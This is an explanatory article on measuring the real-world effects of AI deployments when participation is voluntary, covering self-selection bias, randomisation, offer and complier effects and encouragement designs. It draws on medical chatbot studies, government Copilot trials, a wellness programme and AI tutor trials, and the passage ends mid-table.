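# Evaluating the real-world effects of AI deployments when participation is voluntary

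## What it means to measure the effects of an AI system in use

Evaluating an AI deployment means working out what changes when people and organisations use an AI system, such as a chatbot that gives health advice, a program that flags suspicious grant applications or an assistant that drafts documents for office staff. Governments, companies and researchers do this to decide whether a system is worth having and whether it does harm. They often use a pilot, which is a limited, temporary deployment meant to inform a decision about wider use.

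Participation in evaluations of AI systems in use is mostly voluntary. Companies choose whether to submit a product to a trial, clinics offer to host pilots, and employees choose whether to use the new tool. Self-selection occurs when people or organisations decide for themselves whether to take part, and participants differ from non-participants as a result. An evaluation can then describe the volunteers accurately and still be a poor guide to everyone else.

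### Testing a model and evaluating a deployment

The most familiar figures about AI systems come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score shows how well a model performs on a test, but not what happens once people rely on the model. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, covers only what happens in use and leaves technical benchmarks out of its scope. It accompanies the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general manual on evaluation, and defines impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether an intervention brought about its intended impacts, how far, how and why. The government still regards benchmark results as crucial evidence that a system works and is safe. It says they can help in judging a system's overall impact on a public service, but that a robust impact evaluation needs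 its own approach and a wider range of evidence.

The two questions can have very different answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied both questions with the same three large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. When the researchers gave a model the full text of a scenario, it named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, and it chose the right course of action, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to the scenarios as if they were facing them at home. They randomly assigned people to use either one of the models or whatever they normally used, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer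 than 34.5% of cases.

The effect of the chatbots is the difference between people who were assigned one and people who were not, rather than the gap between 34.5% and 94.9%. People with no assigned model did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The researchers found no significant difference in the course of action people chose. The conversations partly explain these results. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message contained only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Model scores on exam-style questions about the same conditions were a poor guide to how people would do with the models, since scores above 80% sometimes went with human results below 20%.

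The study's conclusions are limited because its participants acted out written scenarios and were not ill, so it did not observe a real deployment. Its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old by now. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) studies the same problem in newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and argues that the tests are also part of the problem. Benchmark cases are already well organized when the model receives them, so a high score doesn't show how well the model handles a patient's first description.

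People do not always gain less than the test scores would suggest. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, half of whom worked with an LLM. Those students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for the others. This result probably differs from Bean and colleagues' partly because medical students know which details of a case matter and most members of the public do not. If so, the effect of a chatbot depends a good deal on who uses it.

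Other evidence points to the same mismatch between test results and performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that high-scoring systems were often not reliably useful. Documented cases are not a random sample of deployments, so they are good evidence that the failure recurs but don't show how common it is.

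Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a model may predict outcomes accurately without anyone having shown that using its scores to allocate jobs or services improves those outcomes. The effect also depends on how people and institutions respond to the scores.

A trial measures the effect of the model its participants used. If the developer then releases a more accurate model, no participant has seen its correct answers in the cases the old model got wrong. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) offers a partial solution. If the trial recorded the true answer for each case, researchers can check the new model against those answers and treat its correctness as a sign of whether its effect on each person would be positive or negative. This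 gives upper and lower limits on the new model's effect rather than a single estimate.

### The effect as a difference

The effect of a system is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. In *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, the economist Scott Cunningham traces the formal notation for this to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1923 and gives another statistician, Donald Rubin, most of the credit for its wide adoption. In 1974 Rubin defined the causal effect of one treatment relative to another as the outcome under the first minus the outcome under the second. If a woman asks a chatbot about a headache and then stays at home, the chatbot's effect is how she fares minus how she would have fared that evening without it.

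Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without an AI system. Evaluators therefore estimate an average effect over many people, using a comparison group of people or places without the system, whose results stand in for what would have happened. The result depends on the choice of comparison. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with web search and ordinary knowledge, but the same chatbots might have looked useful compared with no help at all. For this reason, the UK government asks evaluators to document exactly what "business as usual" consisted of before the system arrived.

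### Splitting the raw gap

The easiest comparison group to find is the people who did not use the system, but they may already have differed from the users. *The Experimental Ideal*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, illustrates this old problem with American survey data from 2005. Respondents rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. People who go to hospital were probably less healthy to begin with, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than hospitals making them ill.

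Their formula separates the two explanations. Write $D=1$ for users and $D=0$ for non-users, $Y_1$ for a person's result with the system, $Y_0$ for the same person's result without it, and $E$ for an average. Then

$$E[Y_1 \mid D=1]-E[Y_0 \mid D=0]=E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid D=1]+\big(E[Y_0 \mid D=1]-E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

The left side of the equation is the raw gap between users and non-users. The right side is the effect on users plus the difference that would have existed anyway, which Angrist and Pischke call selection bias. The equation requires no assumptions about people's behaviour because it comes from subtracting and adding back the average result users would have had without the system.

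Suppose a monitoring app is available to 1,000 patients with a lung disease, and 400 use it and 600 do not. The table gives invented figures for how many in every 100 go a year without an emergency hospital admission.

| | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 users | 80 (observed) | 76 (never observed) |
| The 600 non-users | 68 (never observed) | 70 (observed) |

The raw gap is 80 minus 70, or 10 points. The effect on users is 80 minus 76, or 4 points. The remaining 6 points (76 minus 70) would have existed without the app, perhaps because the users were younger or took better care of themselves. An evaluator who has only the two observed figures cannot tell whether the app caused all of the gap, some of it or none.

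The difference that would have existed anyway can also make an AI system look worse than it is. In one of the UK government's hypothetical case studies, general practices (family doctors' surgeries) sign up for an AI system much like this app, and the practices with the sickest patients may be the keenest to join. In offices, the bias may well make the tool look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI use and better performance can appear together in an organisation because the adopters were more motivated, or because other changes happened at the same time.

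### Randomisation

Randomisation deals with the difference that would have existed anyway by letting chance decide who gets the system. Suppose evaluators toss a coin for each of the 1,000 patients, give the app to those who come up heads, and make sure they use it. Each group then has roughly 40% natural users and 60% natural non-users, so on average the groups differ only in having the app. The expected result is 72.8 in 100 with the app (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 68) and 72.4 without it (0.4 × 76 + 0.6 × 70). The gap of 0.4 points is the average effect over all 1,000 patients. Chance still leaves some imbalance in any one trial, and about 500 patients a side are too few to distinguish an effect this small from zero. If some patients refuse the app, the comparison gives the effect of offering it (the offer effect). Estimating the effect on those who use it because of the offer (the complier effect)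 requires further assumptions.

### Four points at which people choose

Random assignment can compare only the people who take part in a study. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc., who worked in pairs, with 97 pairs in each of two conditions. All of them had registered for an "AI Training Day", so the results apply to people who sign up for such events. The research organisation METR raises a related concern in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Its trial barred programmers from using AI on half their tasks, so those who rely on AI most may have declined to join.

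Voluntary choices affect an evaluation at four points, one of which is a firm's decision to join a scheme. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) presents FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that is building a facility for trials of commercial AI systems with large panels of remote participants. Sponsoring organisations lead these trials. A company that doubts its own product can stay away, and there may then be no results for that product.

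Sites also choose whether to host a pilot. In the UK government's case study, 300 of England's roughly 6,000 general practices register for the first year. These practices wanted the system, and they may have had the time, staff or patients to make good use of it.

When people choose whether to use an AI tool, those who use it may differ from those who don't. Symptomate is a free public website where people check their symptoms, and for 28 weeks in 2025 visitors could choose either its established questionnaire or a new LLM chat. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses the 116,890 completed sessions. If people who chatted were more willing to see a doctor than those who filled in the questionnaire, the chat might be the reason, or different sorts of people might have chosen each tool.

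Finally, the people a system affects decide whether they appear in the data. They can refuse monitoring, ignore a survey or leave a harm unreported. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a large research organisation that gave 550 employees licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in May 2024. The organisation chose the group to mirror its workforce in age, gender, type of work and experience with AI. It invited every licence holder to each round of its survey, and 90 people answered the round held in March and April 2025. Because those 90 chose to respond, they may not mirror the workforce, even though the 550 were selected to do so.

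### What a regulator has to decide

A regulator, here a public body with power over whether and how others may use a system, can allow the system, restrict it to certain uses or users, extend it to new places, or withdraw it. Each decision affects people who never volunteered to take part. The quantity that includes them is the average treatment effect, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as the average of individual effects across the potentially treated population.

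A regulator with less information could make the wrong decision about the invented app. Suppose it is considering whether to extend the app to the 600 patients who do not use it. Based on the raw gap of 10 points, it would expect 60 fewer of them to need an emergency admission each year. Based on the 4-point effect among users, it would expect 24 fewer. In fact, 12 more would be admitted, perhaps because they would trust the app and put off calling the doctor. Withdrawing the app altogether would also be a mistake, since the 400 present users benefit from it. The sensible decision is to restrict the app, but the regulator needs to know the effect on both groups to reach it.

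*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that the effect on the treated differs from the effect on the untreated only when both the effect and the rate at which people take the treatment vary between groups. If everybody gained equally from the app, researchers could measure its effect on volunteers as well as on anyone else, although the raw gap between users and non-users would still be a misleading estimate.

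Many evaluations openly measure only the effect on the treated. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, compares adopters of generative AI with a weighted combination of other banks, and states its target as the average change in productivity "among banks that chose to adopt". This is a reasonable target, but a banking supervisor who wants to know what would happen if the remaining banks adopted AI needs a different estimate. To use the study's estimate for that purpose, the supervisor would have to argue that the remaining banks resemble the adopters.

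Even if a tool stays optional, its effect on the people who first opted in may not hold for later users. If the regulator merely permits the app and the same 400 patients keep using it, 4 points is the right figure for them. But permission tends to change who uses a tool. Later users may be less keen or less able than early ones, and an employer or clinic may adopt the system for people who would not have chosen it.

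Some people affected by an AI system have no choice about taking part. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that scores job applicants. The employer mainly sees how the people it hired perform, so checking the scores against past employees' records leaves out the applicants it rejected. When the evidence does not support how an institution is using a system, they propose narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reviewing past decisions. In this case, such a review would mean going back to the rejected applicants.

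## Self-selection by users

Most evaluations of workplace AI tools study employees who wanted the tool. Few include a second, more reliable estimate, so it is hard to tell from them alone how much self-selection has distorted the results. A study of a workplace health programme did include one, and the error from self-selection was large.

### One programme, analysed in two ways

Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, evaluated a two-year wellness programme that they designed for staff at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, starting in 2016. Employees who joined had a health screening and filled in a questionnaire about their habits. They could then attend classes such as weight management and tai chi. The programme offered cash rewards for completing each step, and paid time off to do so.

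The researchers invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 did so by completing a survey. They randomly assigned 3,300 of them to receive an offer of the programme and the other 1,534 to a comparison group that could not join it. In the first year, 56% of those with an offer completed the screening and the questionnaire. "Participants" below refers to this group.

The researchers could analyze these data in two ways. One ignores the comparison group and compares the 56% who took part with the 44% who did not, which is roughly what an employer could do with its own records. The other uses the random assignment to compare everyone who received the offer, whether or not they took it up, with everyone who did not receive it.

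Aaron Carroll set out the first-year results by offer and by participation on the health research blog The Incidental Economist. Of all employees offered the programme, 10.8% left their jobs during the year, against 12% of the comparison group. A difference that small could easily be chance, and after 30 months it had disappeared. Among employees with the offer, 7.2% of participants left in the first year, against 15.4% of non-participants. An employer with only the figures by participation might well conclude that the programme halved staff turnover.

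The contrast is starker for gym visits. Participants went to the campus gym 7.4 times in the year and non-participants 3.8 times, but the averages for people with and without the offer were 5.8 and 5.9. Participants also spent $137 a month less on medical care than non-participants, but spending for everyone with the offer was about $11 a month higher than for the comparison group, and that $11 difference was not statistically significant.

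The programme had attracted people who already looked good on these measures. In the 13 months before it began, future participants had spent $115 a month less on medical care than non-participants. They had also gone to the gym more, and more of them had run in the local races. This is selection on levels, in which people join a scheme because they already look good on its measure, without changing their behaviour. But the participants had also taken more sick leave and worked fewer long weeks, and they were more likely than non-participants to have had some medical spending. An evaluator who assumed that volunteers are healthier and harder-working would have been partly wrong.

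Jones and colleagues then compared their results with 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. Their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects compatible with their data, excluded 94 of the 112. Self-selection probably explains much of the disagreement, since their own comparison of participants with non-participants agreed with earlier studies that used the same method. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the intervals also excluded 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials. Jones and colleagues suggest that journals and authors had tended not to publish disappointing results.

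### Why adjustment did not remove the gap

The usual remedy is statistical adjustment, which compares participants with non-participants who have similar recorded characteristics. The Illinois researchers had unusually good records, including each person's age, sex, race, pay and type of job, and most people's medical spending for the previous year. They also had gym visits from the university's entry system and survey answers on smoking, drinking, health and working hours. A selection algorithm chose, from all these variables and their pairwise combinations, those that best predicted either the outcome or participation.

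The table shows the results of adjustment, using figures from the published article, which differ slightly from the blog's. The last column gives the trial's estimates of the effect on people who took part because of the offer (the complier effect). None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | The same, after adjustment | Estimate from the randomised comparison |
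|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 |
| Gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Left their job (percentage points) | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.2 |
| Ran in a local race (percentage points) | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 |

In the published article, adjustment reduced the differences by between a fifth and three fifths, although Carroll wrote that they were "unchanged". Most of the error in the spending and departure figures remained. David Molitor, one of the researchers, told Carroll that if the team had published only these analyses, the headline could have been that the programme cut costs, increased exercise and improved staff retention, even after controlling for many other factors.

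Adjustment works only if a particular condition holds. Write $X$ for the recorded characteristics and, as before, $Y_0$ for a person's result without the programme and $D$ for whether the person takes part. For every set of characteristics $x$, the condition is

$$E[Y_0 \mid D=1, X=x]=E[Y_0 \mid D=0, X=x]$$

Comparing participants with non-participants who have identical records assumes that the two groups would have fared equally well, on average, without the programme. An evaluator cannot check this assumption without a randomised comparison group.

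The condition failed in Illinois, where Jones and colleagues conclude that people joined partly on the basis of their spending and habits in that same year, beyond what their past records predicted. For example, two employees may have the same age, pay and medical history, but one is looking for a job elsewhere and has little reason to book a screening for a two-year programme, which health records would not show. Also, anyone who resigned before completing the screening counted as a non-participant, which by itself would widen the gap in departures between participants and non-participants.

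### The British government's evaluations of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Several British government departments tried it from autumn 2024 and published evaluations. Evaluating Copilot involves the same difficulty as in Illinois, and staff also chose whether to complete the surveys and diaries that supplied most of the results.

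The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial, in which twelve organisations gave licences to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. Near the end, a survey invited users to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

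This trial had no comparison group. Each respondent had to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and the 26-minute figure averages these guesses across the 7,115 people who replied, about 36% of licence-holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but in usage records covering 14,500 people, about 20% of licence-holders were inactive in any given 30 days. These measures differ, since someone may use a tool in October and drop it by December, but they suggest that people who rarely used Copilot tended not to answer.

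With this much non-response, the average time saved could fall anywhere in a wide range. If the 12,885 people who did not reply saved as much time as those who did, the average over all 20,000 was 26 minutes, but if they saved nothing, it was about 9 minutes. The survey gives no way of choosing between these figures, and both assume that respondents estimated their own savings accurately. The trial is better evidence about which programs people used Copilot in and whether they liked it. Of those who responded, 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

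The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) comes from one of the same twelve organisations. The department had 1,000 licences. It gave about 70% to volunteers and 30% to a random sample of staff, drawn to represent different grades and parts of the department. The random sample was a sensible attempt to learn about people who had not volunteered. In November the department asked licence-holders to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week, whether or not they used it. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

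Volunteers wrote 82% of those diaries and randomly chosen staff wrote 18%. If the licences were split exactly 70 to 30, about 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen staff. Self-selection therefore also affected who returned a diary. The department tested for this and confirmed that volunteers were over-represented, but it decided not to give the other diaries extra weight because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

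That reasoning is weak. About 54 people in the random group wrote diaries, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. They were also the minority of the group who replied, so they may have been its most enthusiastic members. The department acknowledges that there may be biases it could not identify.

The department could have run a much stronger study by comparing the staff who received a licence in the random draw with those in the same draw who did not. It would have needed to collect the same information from both groups, preferably from records, so that nobody could opt out. Instead, it asked diary-keepers to name a similar colleague without Copilot, and used the names to recruit small groups for interviews and observed tasks. The six people without licences who were interviewed had not noticed any gain in productivity among colleagues with Copilot. The department also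 found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a large comparison group, unlike the other two. The department gave 3,549 licences to central office staff, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis, to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. In February 2025 it surveyed all of them, and 1,716 replied (48%). In March it surveyed 9,300 staff without licences, chosen at random within grades and business areas to resemble the users, and 2,535 replied (27%). Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

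Before any adjustment, users spent 10 minutes a day less than non-users. The gap was 11 minutes after the analysts adjusted for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health conditions. It rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI, and stayed there when they added experience with AI tools. They had chosen this last version as their main estimate before collecting the data, so its result did not influence their choice.

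The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on some tasks anyway, for example because they like refining their emails, which would hide part of the saving in the raw figures. This may be true, but the department has no measurements from before the trial to test it. Users and non-users were fairly similar in grade and age but differed greatly in their enthusiasm for AI. Adjusting for that enthusiasm nearly doubled the estimate, so adjusting for an attitude or workload that the survey did not record could change it just as much, in either direction. The department also warns elsewhere in the evaluation that self-selection may have led it to overestimate the benefits.

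Another problem is that users had been using Copilot for months when the department asked how interested they had been on first hearing about it. Some who had been lukewarm may have come to like it and wrongly remembered being keen from the start. The analysis would then match these users with non-users who really had been keen. If keen people spend longer on routine tasks, as the department supposes, those non-users would have been slower than the matched users even if nobody had used Copilot, and the estimated time saving would be too big. Adjusting for something that the tool may have changed can therefore add bias instead of removing it.

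The size of the estimate is also suspicious. The department's figure of 19 minutes is an average across eight tasks. Its estimates for the individual tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes a day. Not everyone does all eight tasks, so the total may not apply to any real user. Still, savings that large are hard to reconcile with the users' own answers, since only 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

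Finally, the two groups replied at different rates. Users who liked Copilot had a reason to reply, and to reply favourably, because their licences were due to end in March and 77% were extremely interested in keeping them. It is harder to guess which non-users would reply. Among those who replied, licence-holders reported less time on routine tasks and more satisfaction with their jobs than similar staff without licences, but the design cannot show how much of either difference Copilot caused.

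Australia's Digital Transformation Agency evaluated an earlier trial of the same product, which ran from January to June 2024 with more than 5,765 licences. Government agencies nominated the staff, so users often did not choose themselves, but the allocation was still not random. As in the Government Digital Service's trial, participants estimated their own time savings, which they put at around an hour when summarising, writing first drafts or searching for information. Only a third of them used Copilot every day, so multiplying that hour by the number of licences would greatly overstate the total time saved.

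### Randomised trials among volunteers

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a much stronger test of Copilot, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited at least twice as many willing workers as it had licences for the study, and the licences were assigned among them at random. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, took their results from the usage logs of Microsoft's programs. Using logs instead of a survey avoided the kind of non-response that weakens the British results. It also meant that workers didn't have to estimate their own savings, which can differ a good deal from logged savings.

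Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without. This is the effect of being offered a licence, so it includes people who hardly used the tool. The estimated saving is 3.6 hours a week for workers whom the licence led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks, but this relies on further assumptions. Regular users also appeared to finish documents faster. Time spent in meetings did not change.

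Workers in Dillon and colleagues' trial used Copilot more in Teams, the video-meeting program, than anywhere else. Given the result for meetings, Copilot's popularity in a program is evidently a poor guide to whether people spend less time there. This matters for reading the British evaluations, because Teams was also where most staff used Copilot in the Government Digital Service's trial, and meeting summaries were the most common entry in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. A good summary may still be useful for other reasons.

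The British departments were probably right about the direction of the effect on email. The Department for Work and Pensions' estimate of 25 minutes a day lies between Dillon and colleagues' figure for everyone with a licence and their figure for regular users, which works out at about 43 minutes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two studies measured different things in different years, and their agreement on email does not show that the estimates for the other seven tasks are right.

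Dillon and colleagues' trial did not fully eliminate self-selection. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, all of which were interested in adopting Copilot early, and the researchers say that firms may have picked workers who were particularly likely to be enthusiastic. Some workers in the comparison group obtained licences, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

The Central Bank of Ireland also ran a small randomised trial among volunteers, using a different tool. For *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 volunteers, about 7% of the bank's staff. Each volunteer chose either to answer questions about insurers' reports or to analyse a set of insurance data. The volunteers first took a test without AI, and were then randomly assigned to do the main task with or without an AI tool.

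On the documents task, people with the tool scored 17% higher and finished in 33 minutes on average, against 50 for the others. On the data task, they scored 12% lower, with no significant difference in time. Participants reported their own times, but graders marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. The data task result is more instructive here because the tool made the work worse even though the participants had volunteered for an AI trial and picked the task themselves. If the bank had given the tool to every volunteer and asked how much time it had saved them, it might never have discovered the drop in quality.

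### When volunteers are the right people to study

A department could reply that self-selection doesn't matter if Copilot is to remain optional, because its users will always be people who chose it, so volunteers are the right group to study.

This is a reasonable argument about whom to study, but it does not settle which comparison group to use. Everyone in the Illinois study was a volunteer. The false results came from comparing the volunteers who took part with those who did not, and they would have been just as false if the university had promised never to make the programme compulsory. A department that fully accepts the argument should still recruit more volunteers than it has licences and assign the licences at random, as Dillon and colleagues did.

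With that kind of comparison group, the argument holds for decisions about the same people, such as whether the Department for Work and Pensions should renew its 3,549 licences. It is weaker for people who volunteer later, as in the hypothetical example of the app for lung patients.

Selection on slopes occurs when people join a scheme because it will change their behaviour or results more than other people's. Suppose the staff who rushed to get a licence had the most email. A randomised trial among them would accurately measure how much time they save, but the next group would save less. Randomising among volunteers therefore deals with selection on levels but not selection on slopes.

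Evidence on whether early volunteers of office AI tools gain more than later ones is thin. The Department for Business and Trade found equal satisfaction among volunteers and randomly chosen staff, which is mildly encouraging, though the finding rests on those 54 diaries. In the Irish study, Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that the people who did worst on the documents task without AI gained most from it. If abler staff tend to volunteer first, early results would understate later users' gains. But people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway, so the difference in gains between weaker and stronger staff may be smaller than it looks.

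Use that is officially optional can be more or less voluntary. Several users at the Department for Work and Pensions told interviewers that they had applied for a Copilot licence mainly because of their manager, and others had applied after a colleague showed them what the tool could do. Results from people who sought the tool out themselves may not reliably predict how these users will fare.

Voluntary use also complicates cost comparisons, because a department pays for licences whether or not anybody uses them. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, 10% of the workers with a licence never opened Copilot, and the average worker used it in 41% of the weeks. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence-holders used it in an average week. The effect on people who choose to use the tool is the right figure if a department can reassign idle licences, but a department that buys a licence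 for every employee has to average the benefit over all of them, including those who never wanted it.

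## Offers, take-up and refusal in trials with volunteers

Researchers can randomly choose whom to offer an AI system, but they can seldom control who uses it. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of Copilot, a tenth of the workers with a licence never opened the program, and some of the comparison group obtained licences anyway. As in the Illinois wellness study, researchers can still get a sound estimate of the offer's effect if they compare the groups as randomly assigned, regardless of who used the system.

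### The offer effect and the complier effect

Suppose a benefits office uses a lottery to offer an AI drafting tool to half of its caseworkers. In the offered group, 40% use the tool, and in the comparison group 5% do, perhaps through a colleague's login. After three months, the offered group clears 0.7 more cases per person per week than the comparison group.

That 0.7 is the offer effect, an average over everyone who received the offer, including the 60% who ignored it. Estimating it requires only a fair lottery and results for everyone in both groups.

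A manager may well want a different figure, which is how much the tool helps someone who actually uses it. Comparing the 40% who used it with the 60% who did not would bring back the self-selection that misled in Illinois. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study with this weakness. About half of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 takes a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile.)

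The complier effect avoids this self-selection. It is the average effect on people who use the system because they were offered it, and would not have used it otherwise. Write $Z=1$ for people who received the offer and $Z=0$ for the comparison group, with $D=1$ for users and $Y$ for the result. Then

$$\text{complier effect}=\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\frac{0.7}{0.40-0.05}=2 \text{ cases a week}$$

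The fraction divides the offer effect by the difference in take-up. To see why the division works, consider 100 caseworkers. Five of them use the tool with or without an offer, and 60 do not use it even with one. The offer changes nothing for these 65, so on average they should do equally well in both groups. The other 35 use the tool only if they receive the offer, so they must account for the whole difference of 70 cases a week, or 2 cases each.

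This reasoning assumes that the offer affects results only through use of the tool. Suppose the offer came with a half-day course on handling cases, and the course alone raised everyone's output by 0.2 cases. Only 0.5 of the 0.7 would then be due to the tool, and the true complier effect would be about 1.4. Low take-up makes this error larger. If the offer had raised use by 10 percentage points instead of 35, the 0.2 cases from the course would have added 2 cases to the estimate.

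The ratio also requires that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. A caseworker who had been using the tool quietly might stop once management began to promote it and log its use. The offer would then lead some people to stop using the tool and others to start, and the ratio would mix the two effects. This seems rare for office software but is hard to rule out, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done in the other group.

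When both assumptions hold, the complier effect is at least as large as the offer effect, but it is not stronger evidence, because its range of uncertainty is wider too. Data compatible with an offer effect of 0.1 to 1.3 cases are compatible with a complier effect of roughly 0.3 to 3.7. The two effects are nearly equal when almost everyone does as assigned. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations. Its ordinary estimates were similar to those that use the logic of this ratio, as one would expect if most classes kept to their assignment.

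### Which figure suits which decision

A regulator deciding whether to permit the drafting tool mainly needs the complier effect, because permission affects the people who would use the tool if they could. This holds only if permission leads roughly the same people to use the tool as the trial's offer did. The offer effect can hide harm when few people take up a tool. If a tool seriously harms the 3% of people who take it up, the offer effect will be only 3% as large as the average harm to them, and a trial of ordinary size would probably miss it.

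If the supplier charges for unused licences, someone deciding whether to fund the tool needs to know the effect of offering it. Buying licences for 100 caseworkers leads to 70 extra cases a week, not 200.

Neither figure is enough to decide whether to make the tool compulsory. The trial contains no information about how the tool would affect the 60 caseworkers in every 100 who turned it down. If they fared worse with it, like the non-users of the invented lung app, a loss of 1.2 cases a week each would cancel all the gain from the 35 compliers. To find out, the office would have to randomise the requirement itself, for example by making the tool compulsory in some teams and optional in others.

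### Encouragement designs

The office in this example can withhold its drafting tool from the comparison group, but nobody can withhold a chatbot that is free on every phone. Evaluators can instead use an encouragement design, in which everyone may use the system and chance decides who is prompted or trained to use it. They then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who was not, and divide the difference in average outcomes by the difference in rates of use, as before.

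The main difficulty is that prompts usually change few people's behaviour. Suppose 30% of people use a chatbot without a prompt and 40% with one. The prompt's effect on the average result is then a tenth of its effect on the people it swayed. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected, so this trial would need about 100 times as many participants as one in which everybody did as assigned. In the caseworker example, where the gap is 35 points, the trial would need about eight times as many.

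An evaluator can strengthen the encouragement with a training course, a tutor's personal attention or a weekly reminder to study. But a course may teach people something useful even if they never open the chatbot, and a reminder to study may improve results by itself. If so, the first assumption fails. One remedy is to give the comparison group equally long training on another subject, though this makes the trial more expensive and no subject is completely neutral.

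An encouragement design also estimates the effect only for compliers, the people who use the chatbot if prompted but not otherwise. The estimate leaves out enthusiasts, who use the chatbot without a prompt, and firm sceptics, who ignore the prompt. It would be a reasonable guide for a public campaign to promote the chatbot, but a poor one for a regulator thinking of withdrawing it, since the heaviest users are among the enthusiasts and would lose most.

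### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities show that the effects depend heavily on who initiates use. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers a trial of the Gemini chatbot's "Guided Learning" feature, which Google ran in Sierra Leone with the organisation Fab AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studies a chatbot that the University of Maryland built into its course websites. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

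| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Pupils behind in maths, over two school years | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| What chance decided | Which classrooms in each school used the tutor | Which one or two of each school's three year groups used it | Which instructors added it to their courses |
| What drove use | Teachers ran lessons with it | Compulsory practice sessions, with the tutor one click away | Links and guidance; use was optional |
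| Use | 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours requested | Nearly all tried the tutor; the median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Offer effect | +0.26 | +0.06 a year | −0.37 between sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

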